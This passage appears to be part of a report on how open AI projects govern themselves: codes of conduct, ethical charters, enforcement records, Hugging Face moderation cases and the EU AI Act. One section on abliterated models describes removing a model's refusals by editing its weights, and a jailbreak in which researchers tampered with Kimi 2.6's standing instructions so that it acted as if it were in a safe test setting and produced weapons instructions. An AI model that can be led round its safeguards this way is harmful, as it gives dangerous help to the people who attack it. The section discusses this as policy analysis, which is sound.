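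Ehmke met strong opposition, and abuse that, according to the Organization for Ethical Source, never stopped. The Covenant spread anyway. In 2016 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, made it easy to add the text to a project. Linux adopted it in 2018, which some of its developers applauded and others resented. By 2020 tens of thousands of projects, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had adopted it. Adopting the text takes only a few minutes, so these figures don't show how many projects apply it. Ehmke told Eye on Design that year that she regarded a project without any code as "a warning sign". She handed the Covenant over to the Organization for Ethical Source in 2021.

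The current version, 3.0, came out in July 2025. Eight volunteers spent 18 months on it and consulted more than two dozen maintainers, moderators and other users of earlier versions. They drafted it in a shared document rather than on GitHub, partly because GitHub is poor at managing documents and partly, one of them told the Organization for Ethical Source, because of harassment.

The volunteers made the language less American and easier to translate. Projects can now use an online tool to fill in their own complaint procedures. The section on sanctions is now called "Addressing and Repairing Harm" and aims to bring offenders safely back into the community where possible. The new text, which one programmer's *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct* reproduces with small changes, also defines its terms more precisely. For example, it defines harassment as violating boundaries that someone has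 explicitly expressed, or continuing to give them unnecessary personal attention after a clear request to stop. It requires members to credit the sources of anything they contribute.

One person the drafters surveyed wanted the new version to give moderators powers beyond those listed in the code. Another wanted it to promise fair treatment by moderators as well as demand good behaviour from everyone else (Organization for Ethical Source, 2025). It is hard to satisfy both, because moderators with wide discretion are harder to hold to a promise of fair treatment.

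### Objections to the Covenant

Some programmers see the Contributor Covenant as left-wing politics. According to the project's page of answers to common complaints, it sets only a minimum of civil and professional behaviour, which people of any ideology should be able to accept. Most people probably can accept the rules against insults and threats, but the list of protected characteristics is more of a political choice, and it keeps changing. Version 2.1 names caste, and version 3.0 adds neurodiversity and language.

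Others think a project should judge contributions only on their quality. The Covenant's defenders answer that anyone who believes this already separates the person from the work, and that the Covenant doesn't require a project to accept bad code. This doesn't address the part of the complaint that a project may lose an excellent programmer because he is rude. They also give a better answer, that a project gains contributors when more people feel safe joining it. They say there is no evidence that codes of conduct make software worse, and they cite research that found diversity and psychological safety important to successful teams. That research is only indirect evidence about what a code of conduct does for an open-source project.

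Another fear is that maintainers will use the code to get rid of people they dislike. The reply is that maintainers could always expel anyone for any reason or none, and that a published code makes arbitrary expulsions less acceptable. That seems right, but the maintainers who wrote the code also decide whether they have followed it, and the page advises people who don't trust them to consider leaving the project.

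Critics worry that a project will punish members for opinions they express elsewhere, perhaps under pressure from social media. The Covenant's defenders point out that only the maintainers can enforce it. It also applies only in the project's own spaces or when someone officially represents the project. This limit matters for AI projects because people usually misuse a model outside the project's spaces.

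### What AI projects changed in the text

BigScience, which built BLOOM, adopted version 2.0 of the Contributor Covenant almost word for word, but left sex characteristics out of the list of protected characteristics, perhaps by accident. BigCode, which built StarCoder, based its code of conduct on version 2.1. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, then adapted BigCode's code.

Compared with version 2.1 of the Contributor Covenant, the AI Alliance's code has these changes, some of which may have begun with BigCode:

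- "Community leaders" have become "community stewards", except in one sentence about warnings that still has the old word.
- A new passage defines the community as people who share a purpose, help one another and build up common knowledge. It borrows from a 2019 article on helping newcomers join open projects.
- The list of good behaviour now begins with "a spirit of understanding and camaraderie".
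- The code gives examples of the spaces it covers, such as the tools members use for online meetings and for reviewing documents.

The rules on harassment, the scope and the escalating sanctions are otherwise nearly the same. When AI Singapore, a national AI programme, adapted version 2.0, it made a more practical change, forbidding members to share links that might contain malware.

None of these three texts mentions harmful uses of a model. The AI Alliance's definition of its community gives improving the "safety, security and trust" of AI as an aim of the coalition, but doesn't tell members what to do or avoid. Suppose a volunteer on Heron, the imaginary voice project, uses the model at home to defraud a stranger. Heron's code, adapted from the Covenant, doesn't apply, because the volunteer is neither in a project space nor representing the project. This limit on the Covenant's scope reassures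 its critics, but it also excludes most misuse.

A code of conduct can still affect the model through what members contribute. The AI Alliance's stewards may reject contributions that conflict with the code, which forbids publishing people's private information without permission. They could therefore refuse a training dataset full of home addresses. Version 3.0 of the Covenant goes slightly further by forbidding members to cause or encourage harm to "any person or group". A moderator could apply this to someone who posts instructions in the project's forum for misusing the model, though probably not to someone who misuses it in private.

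This gap isn't surprising, because the Covenant was written for software projects in general. Of the 35 organisations and projects thanked for comments on version 3.0, only Machine Learning Prague appears to be devoted to AI.

### How BigScience wrote its charter

BigScience wanted its members to agree on values before they trained a model. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, which ran from 2021 to 2022. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. They found where 308 of these contributors lived, across 38 countries. Most members seem to have been unpaid volunteers. Many were computer scientists, but lawyers, philosophers and linguists also took part.

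Drafting began with a shared document in which members could propose values. A group then met biweekly for several months, and between meetings members argued in chat channels and in comments on the draft. Most people had little time for this, and participation picked up only once there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in ethics and law made a final revision. Members adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had skipped the discussions but gave them less room for detailed objections.

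Members settled disagreements by consensus, which meant talking until they had dealt with all the major objections, even if some people still disagreed. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, report that in a few cases members asked one of the project's core organisers to decide. Consensus took time, and the project had a fixed slot on a French public supercomputer. When a deadline approached, the company Hugging Face often put in its own resources to finish the work. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help. Hugging Face therefore had more influence on this volunteer project than the consensus process alone would suggest.

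Jernite and colleagues rejected the main Western theories of ethics as a basis for the charter, because they thought these theories aimed at a single definition of each value. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist and balance one another. BigScience lists five values that it considers worth having for their own sake:

- inclusivity, which means a sense of belonging as well as the absence of discrimination;
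- diversity of cultures, disciplines and institutions;
- reproducibility, so that other researchers can repeat the work;
- openness, both in how the project works and in what it releases;
- responsibility, which each member bears individually and all of them share, for effects on society and the environment.

Other values are means to these ends, and the project may replace them. For example, working across disciplines serves inclusivity, and making a multilingual model serves diversity.

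The charter does not rank its five values, which made it easier for a thousand people to accept but gave them little help when two values conflicted. For instance, openness was a reason to give everyone access to BLOOM, but responsibility was a reason to deny it to some people. On this question, BigScience acknowledges in the charter that nobody can predict every use of the model, then writes, "we defer to our license and model card for further information."

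### Charter, code, licence and model card

*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) gives three documents different roles. The charter covers how people *ought* to use a technology, the licence how they *shall* use it, and the model card how they *can* use it. The scheme does not include the code of conduct.

| Document | Whom it addresses | What it covers | Example from BigScience |
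|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical charter | Members of the project | What the project values | Openness and responsibility |
| Code of conduct | Members of the project | How they behave towards each other | No harassment |
| Licence | Anyone who uses the model or passes it on | What they may do with it | No medical advice |
| Model card | Anyone who wants to understand the model | What it can do and where it fails | Intended uses and test results |

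Reproducibility shows how the documents fit together. The charter lists it as a value, the licence permits researchers to reuse and study BLOOM, and the model card describes the hardware needed to repeat the training. If the card showed that only a few laboratories owned such hardware, members would have a reason to reconsider what they had meant by reproducibility.

To write the model card, members had to list BLOOM's likely misuses and the tasks for which it was unsuitable, and they also used that list when they chose which uses the licence would forbid.

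### BigCode's record of its decisions

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes who ran the project, who paid for it and how members made decisions, in detail that few projects provide. By May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants in 62 countries, all of whom had to follow the code of conduct. Membership was less open than in many software projects because applicants needed a professional research background. Working groups handled most disputes, and a steering committee led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow had final authority.

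The most useful part of the card deals with consent. BigCode trained StarCoder on The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte collection of code from GitHub. Its authors had published the code under permissive licences, but many had chosen those licences before anyone trained large models on code. BigCode therefore let them withdraw it. In November 2022 it launched a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which worked as follows:

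1. A programmer entered a GitHub username and saw which of that user's repositories, or code collections, were in the dataset.
2. The tool produced a link for a removal request, which took two clicks for someone already logged in to GitHub.
3. BigCode checked automatically that the request came from the same username.
4. It left the code out of future versions of The Stack.

Only 44 people had withdrawn their code from The Stack by the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. Programmers may not have minded, but most GitHub users had probably never heard of the withdrawal tool, and the deadline for StarCoder's data was February 2023, about three months after the tool appeared. None of the people BigCode interviewed wanted to withdraw, but its interviews and workshops involved only 50 people, mainly from North America and Europe. Some of those who did withdraw said that BigCode should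 have asked permission first. Others thought it unfair to use their work without paying, or considered their code too bad to learn from.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal had limits. An owner's request doesn't cover copies of the code that other people may have put in their own repositories. Removing code from the dataset also doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from it. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms require them to update their copies to the latest version, but BigCode depends on them to do so.

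The card includes details that outsiders can check. For example, BigCode hired 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal information in code samples, and set their pay to match the purchasing power of the highest state minimum wage in the United States, then $16.50 an hour. Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only code whose licence did not require attribution, but the dataset's terms require users to give attribution where a licence calls for it.

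### A company team's charter

A Hugging Face team wrote a charter for a project on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of material, such as text and pictures. It published the charter on 19 May 2022 as *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*. The drafting was much simpler than at BigScience because one group of researchers and engineers led the discussions, with advice from specialists in ethics, data and privacy.

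The company team was more explicit about harmful uses than BigScience had been in its charter. The misuses it wanted to prevent included harassment, deliberate falsehoods and careless use in medicine, law, finance or immigration. It also admitted that its values could conflict. For example, sharing a dataset helps other researchers repeat the work but may expose the people whose data is in it. The team proposed to weigh such cases one by one. A small team can do this easily, but outsiders have to trust its judgement, and its charter gives them no way to challenge a decision.

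### Whether charters change what projects do

Critics complain that charters are too vague to guide anyone. A project can declare that it values fairness without committing to any specific action, which leaves no rule for anyone to break. Pistilli and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, concede much of this. They write that most AI charters describe principles and risks but rarely explain how to reach the goals, and that a charter on its own is hard to enforce. They also warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles suit it.

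One argument for a project writing its own charter at the start is that members have to explain to each other what they care about, and can then refer to the charter when they write the licence or choose the data. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, likewise credits the project's charter with guiding choices throughout.

*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that members of the BLOOM project first considered banning commercial use when they chose the model's licence. They wanted researchers everywhere to have the model, in line with openness, and they wanted to limit harm, in line with responsibility. But commercial use was hard to define, and whether a use was commercial often had little to do with how dangerous it was. A charity's chatbot that gives bad medical advice can hurt people as much as a company's can. The members therefore allowed commercial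 use and listed forbidden uses that were especially risky or contradicted the project's values.

It is less clear that the charter caused this choice. Commercial use would have been hard to define even without a charter, and the same two values could have justified banning it. The organisers had also named openness, inclusion and responsibility in their application for computing time before members drafted the charter, so the charter may partly have recorded what they already believed. The main accounts of its influence come from participants in the project, some of whom helped write the charter. Nobody seems to have compared similar projects with and without one.

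BigCode's withdrawal tool better answers the complaint about missing duties. BigCode said that programmers should have a say in how others use their work, and then gave them a withdrawal procedure, planned updates every three months and an address for complaints. A programmer who withdrew their code could search the next version of The Stack to check whether BigCode had removed it.

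## How the codes are enforced, by projects and by hosting platforms

Mitchell's *Ethical Subcommons Starter Kit* divides enforcing a code of conduct into four tasks: noticing questionable behaviour, judging whether it breaks the code, choosing a remedy, and following through so that the remedy works. Mitchell warns that if a project fails at any of these and people find out, its code becomes a "dead letter" that inspires those who already agree with it but is useless against those who don't.

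A project can enforce its code mainly by withholding things from people. It can ignore someone's requests for help, shut them out of the bug tracker, take away their title or keep them out of its events. A hosting platform can also act on the model itself by hiding it, restricting who may download it or deleting it.

### From a private warning to a permanent ban

Codes based on the Contributor Covenant set out a ladder of sanctions. The AI Alliance uses these four steps, which trace back to a ladder that Mozilla developed:

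| Step | Behaviour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Inappropriate language or other unprofessional behaviour | A private written explanation of what was wrong, and perhaps a request for a public apology |
| Warning | A violation through one incident or several | No contact with the people involved for a set period, including on social media |
| Temporary ban | A serious violation, including sustained bad behaviour | No communication with the community for a set period |
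| Permanent ban | A pattern of violations, harassment of a person, or aggression towards a group | No further public interaction within the community |

Mitchell's practical reason for starting gently is that everyone breaks a rule sooner or later, so a small community that expels a member for each infraction will shrink.

Members of the AI Alliance submit complaints through a form on its website. The community stewards then investigate, decide whether the behaviour broke the code, and choose the sanction. They must protect the privacy of whoever complained. The code includes no appeal process and doesn't specify who hears a complaint about a steward. The stewards also have no power over social media platforms, so they can enforce the ban on social media contact only if someone reports a breach.

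In the Linux kernel project, a Code of Conduct Committee handles complaints and recommends sanctions, but a separate Technical Advisory Board must approve the sanctions by a two-thirds vote, according to the kernel documentation's *Linux Kernel Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct Interpretation*. Committee members who also sit on the board don't vote, and the public reports must show how each board member voted.

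In one case, the committee acted against Kent Overstreet, who maintains the bcachefs file system, over an email discussion. It announced the decision on the public mailing list, and Phoronix's *Linux CoC Announces Decision Following Recent Bcachefs Drama* reported that Linux would apparently accept no contributions from him for version 6.13. A sanction like this needs the cooperation of the maintainers who accept contributions. It also affects bcachefs users, who did nothing wrong but have to wait for his fixes.

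### How often people invoke a code

The best evidence on everyday enforcement comes from ordinary open-source software. In *Code of Conduct Conversations in Open Source Software Projects on Github*, Li, Pandurangan and colleagues (2021) examined about 52,000 public repositories, most of them popular, and found a code of conduct in roughly one in eight. They then collected 3,824 public discussions that mentioned a code and classified a random sample of 400.

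In 36 of the 400 discussions (9%), someone cited the code of conduct to object to another person's behaviour. Another 69 were about adding a code, 43 contained reminders to newcomers to read it, and five were complaints about how maintainers had applied it. Many of the rest were automated messages or irrelevant. The sample included only public discussions that mention a code, so the 9% leaves out private complaints and insults that nobody challenged.

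The person citing the code was usually a project member or contributor. The most common offence was an aggressive tone, and the offender was often a user angry about a bug or an unwelcome change. Some offenders apologised and edited their comments, while others argued. Many never replied, sometimes because the moderator had closed the discussion. Li and colleagues could not tell whether a warning had worked when the offender did not reply.

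Several cases concerned language. One developer titled a proposed change "Sent all girls to factory", meaning he had got a programming tool called factory_girl to work. He explained the phrase using a German idiom, but the moderator thought the title would put women off joining the project. In another project, a moderator told a user to be careful with the word "unacceptable". Both users politely changed their wording, but the cases show that a code can be enforced against people whose only fault is imperfect English, which matters for AI projects with members in dozens of countries.

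The maintainers of Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript code, removed one of their fellow maintainers, citing the project's code of conduct. He had attacked the company Palantir for its work with the US immigration agency ICE and called the people involved "human garbage". A critic accused the other maintainers of cowardice and of avoiding the political question, and at least 49 comments followed. The maintainers replied that they had removed him for the insults, and they later rewrote the code of conduct to make it less vague.

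Li and colleagues suggest that projects leave some offending comments visible after moderating them, as a kind of case law, so that members can see what isn't allowed. But this also leaves insults visible, and the people they target may not want them kept as examples.

### Whether adopting a code changes a project

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adoption*, studied 158,735 repositories with a code of conduct and found that more than three quarters had never revised it. About 72% of the code-of-conduct files gave an email address. Nearly all the others linked to an outside website, but a link may lead only to the template's home page, where nobody will investigate a complaint.

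Sun and colleagues also compared projects that adopted a code with projects that didn't, matching them on features such as age and programming language. They tracked how the numbers of people joining and leaving changed. Projects with a code attracted more new contributors in both the short and long term. More existing contributors also left at first, but adopting a code had little lasting effect on departures.

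This is stronger evidence than the Covenant's defenders had before. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that a code mattered less to newcomers than any other factor studied. But a project that adopts a code may become more welcoming in other ways at the same time, such as by answering beginners' questions, and matching can't fully separate these effects. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone enforced the codes. Newcomers can see that a project has a code before they join, but they usually find out how it handles complaints only later. Sun and colleagues cite interviews with contributors from minority groups, who took a code as a sign of safety, but that sign is misleading if nobody answers complaints.

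*A Bot-based Approach to Manage Codes of Conduct in Open-Source Projects* (2025) proposes bots that help maintainers write a code, watch discussions and enforce the rules. A bot could help maintainers notice violations, since it can read every comment, but it is less clear that it could judge them. A bot that looked for offensive phrases might well have flagged the factory_girl title, even though it referred to software.

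### The records that projects publish

Some older software projects publish what happened to the complaints they received. Fedora, which makes an operating system based on Linux, opened 106 reports from 2020 to 2025. It issued 23 warnings, 13 milder restrictions that it calls moderations, four suspensions and two bans, so most of its penalties were light.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how people behave. Linux is one of the largest open-source projects in the world, yet its committee received only six reports in a year. It classed one as unacceptable behaviour and resolved it with the person concerned, according to the Linux Kernel Code of Conduct Committee's *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025* (2025). The Linux Kernel Code of Conduct Committee's *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025* (2026) explains that all three reports in the next half-year concerned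 the code's scope and enforcement, and that two were about comments outside that scope. Django, a toolkit for building websites, received four reports in 2025. It attributed the low number partly to a new group of moderators who dealt with small infractions directly. Faster enforcement can therefore reduce the number of formal complaints.

The number of reports can also be low because people don't complain. In a 2017 GitHub survey cited by Sun and colleagues, around 17% of contributors had experienced or witnessed a serious incident such as sexual harassment or stalking. Readers might not expect incidents to be that common from six reports a year, but the survey covered many projects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

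Descriptions of individual cases are more informative than totals. The *Transparency report for May 2025* from GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, describes a one-month ban from a channel for someone who had broken the code before, and a warning over ableist language. It also lists complaints on which GNOME took no action, including one against its own moderators. From these details, readers can see that repeat offenders get heavier penalties and form some opinion of whether the penalties are fair. Enforcement takes a lot of time. The Python Code of Conduct Working Group met 17 times in 2024 to deal with 20 reports and other business, according to the volunteer group's *Code of Conduct WG transparency report 2024*.

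BigScience, BigCode and the AI Alliance don't seem to have published comparable records. The written rules of AI projects are easier to study. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) traced 109 documents from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three toolkits for building AI models, through more than 1,700 changes. Rules on everyday work, such as how to submit code, generally appeared early and changed often. Rules on roles and hierarchy differed much more between the projects, and many appeared late. These findings don't show what happened when somebody broke a rule. Qiu and colleagues also point out that GitHub's checklist for projects records whether a code of conduct exists but offers little guidance on what to put in it.

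Without enforcement records, outsiders can't tell whether an AI project with no known sanctions has well-behaved members or ignores complaints. They can't check whether it treats everyone alike, either. Companies provide staff and computing power for many of these projects, so a volunteer might reasonably wonder whether the stewards would suspend an engineer whose employer pays for the computers. Outsiders also can't know whether any project has disciplined a member for helping people misuse a model.

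### What Hugging Face can do about a model

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) argues that AI models are among the hardest things platforms have had to moderate, because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can tell whether a photograph breaks a rule by looking at it, but an image generator that has produced nothing illegal so far may still be able to produce thousands of illegal pictures later.

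Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023 and made consent its central value. The company aimed to let users and model owners settle most conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary" (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the policy bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that the company may also act on unlisted content if advances in AI create new risks.

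Most of these rules concern what a file contains or shows, but one in the version dated 10 April 2025 also covers what people could do with a model. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives platforms' terms. Potential misuse is closer to the real danger than a file's contents are, but it is harder to judge.

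Hugging Face relies heavily on users to notice problems. Anyone who reports a model, dataset or app chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description, which opens a public discussion on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reports about comments go to the moderation team instead. A public report lets the owner answer and others learn from the decision. But it also draws attention to the model, which a woman who finds a model of her own face may not want.

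Private reports do reach Hugging Face. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of an app that the company had flagged it after a private report about images in its gallery. The owner could still edit the app, and Hugging Face offered to reinstate it once the images were gone or safeguards were in place. The staff member also recommended reviewing users' images before displaying them. The remedy was proportionate and gave the owner a clear way to get the app reinstated.

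Hugging Face has several options short of deletion. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* from 2023 describes them:

- The owner can add a "Not For All Audiences" label, which makes visitors click through a warning.
- The company can make a model less prominent in its feeds and list of trending models.
- It can ask the owner to turn on gating, so that people have to request access.
- It can ask the owner to make the model private.
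- It can disable access altogether.

The company may also suspend or close the owner's account. Someone who disagrees can complain to the company and then take the dispute to a certified outside body under the EU's Digital Services Act, an option that members of the AI Alliance don't have. But according to ConductAtlas, the policy sets no deadline for resolving a complaint.

### GPT-4chan

The first well-known test came before most of these tools existed. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the board. By his account, they wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts in one day. He also published the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face.

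KCramer made the first complaint in *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's page. KCramer accepted the training but objected to letting the bots post more than 30,000 unfiltered messages. A medical doctor who researches safety argued that the model should not be freely available. She suggested using the system that medicine uses for sensitive data, in which researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

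Kilcher asked her for a concrete harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with the freely available models GPT-2 or GPT-J. He was arguing about marginal risk two years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their method. The argument had some force, since anyone with the data and skill could have repeated his training. But his release spared them that work, and another participant replied that the model's exceptional tendency to produce abuse set it apart from most others, especially if someone automated it.

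Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the company had left the model up after much internal debate. The model card and Kilcher's video carried warnings about it, and the company had disabled the tool for trying the model on its website. Delangue also thought researchers could learn from the model, partly because it had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, which exposed weaknesses in the test.

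Delangue said that Hugging Face was developing a gating feature. Several participants asked why the model should stay available until the feature was ready, and the company rushed out a first version, which was live by 7 June. Fortune (2022) reported that people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. When a user complained that he could no longer load it, another user posted links to copies of the files on GitHub and the Internet Archive.

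On 21 June two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning the deployment. They wrote that Kilcher's "actions deserve censure", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Hundreds of researchers and developers signed the statement, according to The Gradient. The signatories included people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

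The letter criticized Kilcher but couldn't lead to a suspension, because he belonged to no project that could suspend him. Hugging Face could impose a penalty and responded quickly to complaints, but it had to develop its remedy during the dispute. By the time it could apply the remedy, it had no control over the copies already made.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai hosted most of the nearly 35,000 models of identifiable people that the Oxford researchers counted. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, it announced that it would ban such models. It gave uploaders a short time before removing them. Users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord, and they moved copies to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000 of the models.

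Journalists identified many of the uploads. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found accounts that had uploaded large numbers of the models, including one whose profile mentioned the archive. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses shortly before publication, the company had not banned the uploaders. Its spokeswoman replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and encouraged people to report it. That answer is weak, given that one uploader's profile openly referred to the source of the files.

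Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but a file that reproduces a woman's face can make an ordinary portrait as well as pornography, so a moderator has to decide what the file is for. Civitai's ban on all models of real people is much easier to apply, but it also removes harmless portraits and political satire.

Payment companies got Civitai to act when years of criticism had not, because the site could not easily do without them. But they are an odd group to decide what a site may host, since they are not accountable to the women in the pictures or to the users, and they could use the same pressure against lawful material that they find embarrassing.

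### Cleaning the LAION-5B dataset

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material, and said outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset that month.

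LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset, on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations supplied lists of known links to child sexual abuse material and digital fingerprints of known images, so LAION could find matches without looking at the pictures. It removed 2,236 confirmed or suspected links and urged everyone still using the old version to switch.

This case was easier than deciding whether a chatbot is too offensive, because child-protection groups already had the lists and the expertise to judge the images. Acting on the finding was also easier because the dataset held links, so an old copy became less dangerous whenever a website deleted one of the images. But LAION could not make anyone discard pictures already downloaded, and the cleaned list did not change models trained on the old one. The images were found very late, more than a year after publication,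 even though the fingerprints that exposed them were not new.

### Models with their refusals removed

In October 2026, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The count includes many copies of the same model in different sizes and formats, and it leaves out altered models whose makers used another name. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

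Hugging Face must know about these models, since anyone can find them with a one-word search. It most likely allows them because they don't clearly break its rules. A model that answers every question contains no sexual image or private address, and the banned categories don't include willingness to answer. The rule on minimising risk before upload might apply to some of them, particularly image models, and Hugging Face could choose to use its power to act on new risks against the rest.

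There are decent reasons to leave altered models up. Researchers need them to find out what the originals can do without safeguards, and shared copies let different teams test the same thing. Unaltered models also refuse some harmless requests. Hugging Face's own staff found that closed models would not read their attack log, and a novelist writing about a poisoning may have the same problem. But the argument that defenders need altered models is weaker than it looks, because Hugging Face was able to continue its investigation with the ordinary GLM-5.2, which still had its safeguards.

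The reason to take down models with their refusals already removed is that they spare less skilled people the work of removing the refusals themselves, as Tse and colleagues warn. The labels that help researchers find these models also help swindlers find them.

Mindgard showed that people can also get round refusals without changing the weights. Its researchers interfered with Kimi 2.6's standing instructions and got the model to respond as if it were running in a safe test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, CBS News reported. People could therefore still get round refusals even if every abliterated model were deleted. But although the specialists described their method as simple, the attack took them a week in all, far longer than the minutes needed to download an abliterated model.

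It makes little sense for Hugging Face to treat all 8,000 altered models alike. An altered version of a small, old model adds almost nothing to what people can do, whereas an altered GLM-5.3 would give them one of the strongest openly available hacking models, with no refusals. The company could concentrate on altered versions of the few models that tests have shown to be dangerous. Gating those might not be enough, because the owner of a gated model normally decides who gets access, and someone who has removed a model's refusals is poorly suited to make that decision. Hugging Face would have to vet the requests itself or disable access.

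### Whether removal fails because copies spread

Civitai's ban probably made it harder to find a model of a particular woman. Opponents of removal often argue that it is pointless because copies survive, as they did for GPT-4chan and Civitai's models. But if Civitai hosted most of the nearly 35,000 models and about 5,000 turned up on Hugging Face, only around one in seven reappeared there, despite an organised effort to save them. The two counts come from different times and used different methods, and other copies may be on private computers or smaller sites.

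How much removal achieves depends on how many people use the surviving copies. Suppose people download an altered model from Hugging Face 100 times a day, and after its removal they download copies elsewhere five times a day. If Hugging Face removes the model after ten days, people will download it about 2,800 times in its first year, compared with 36,500 times if it had stayed up. If the company waits 100 days, the total is about 11,300. In both cases, removal prevents most of the downloads, although anyone determined can still get the model.

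Removing a model promptly can prevent harm from sexual images and harassment even when some copies remain, because that harm depends heavily on how many people have easy access. The number matters much less for a cyberattack by a skilled gang, which needs only one copy. If the gang can't find one, it can take the original weights and remove the refusals itself.

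## Whether governments should set the rules

A project can suspend a member and a platform can delete a file, but neither has any power over a stranger who already has a copy of the model. A law applies even to people who never joined the project or accepted its licence, and courts can fine or imprison those who break it. A law can also make rival developers all wait, so that a cautious one doesn't lose customers to the rest.

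Governments can make a developer test a model or get permission before publishing it, the only stage when anyone can still keep the weights private. They can order a hosting platform to remove a model, or require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to run one. They can also punish users, as laws against fraud already do, though usually only after someone has been hurt. Most of the new laws focus on developers.

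### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider is exempt from the duties to document the model and inform other companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. It must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, which the weights alone would not reveal.

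The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, even if its weights are public. Securing public weights against theft makes little sense, but the other duties still apply.

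By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data therefore took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, took about 3.9 × 10^23. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into pictures or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). By that measure, the rules for general-purpose models cover BLOOM but not the filtered models. BLOOM would have needed about 26 times as much computing to reach the threshold for systemic risk.

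The European Commission says that people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if their modifications are significant, so most of the people behind Qwen's many derivatives probably don't have those duties either.

A licence that restricts use may not count as free and open-source. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that make large users get separate permission. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence seems to be excluded because big resellers need an agreement with Moonshot. The guidelines appear to let a model keep the exemption if its licence restricts uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

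That would make the drafting of a Responsible AI License matter more. If BigScience released BLOOM today, the license's ban on all medical advice might look disproportionate. BigCode's narrower clauses would be more likely to be accepted. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A project that guessed wrong about its license would have to write the technical documentation, which is tedious but manageable for one that already publishes a thorough model card.

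Providers of new models have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though it could not retrieve existing copies of published weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps of this kind in both the Act and its voluntary code of practice.

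### American proposals against Chinese models

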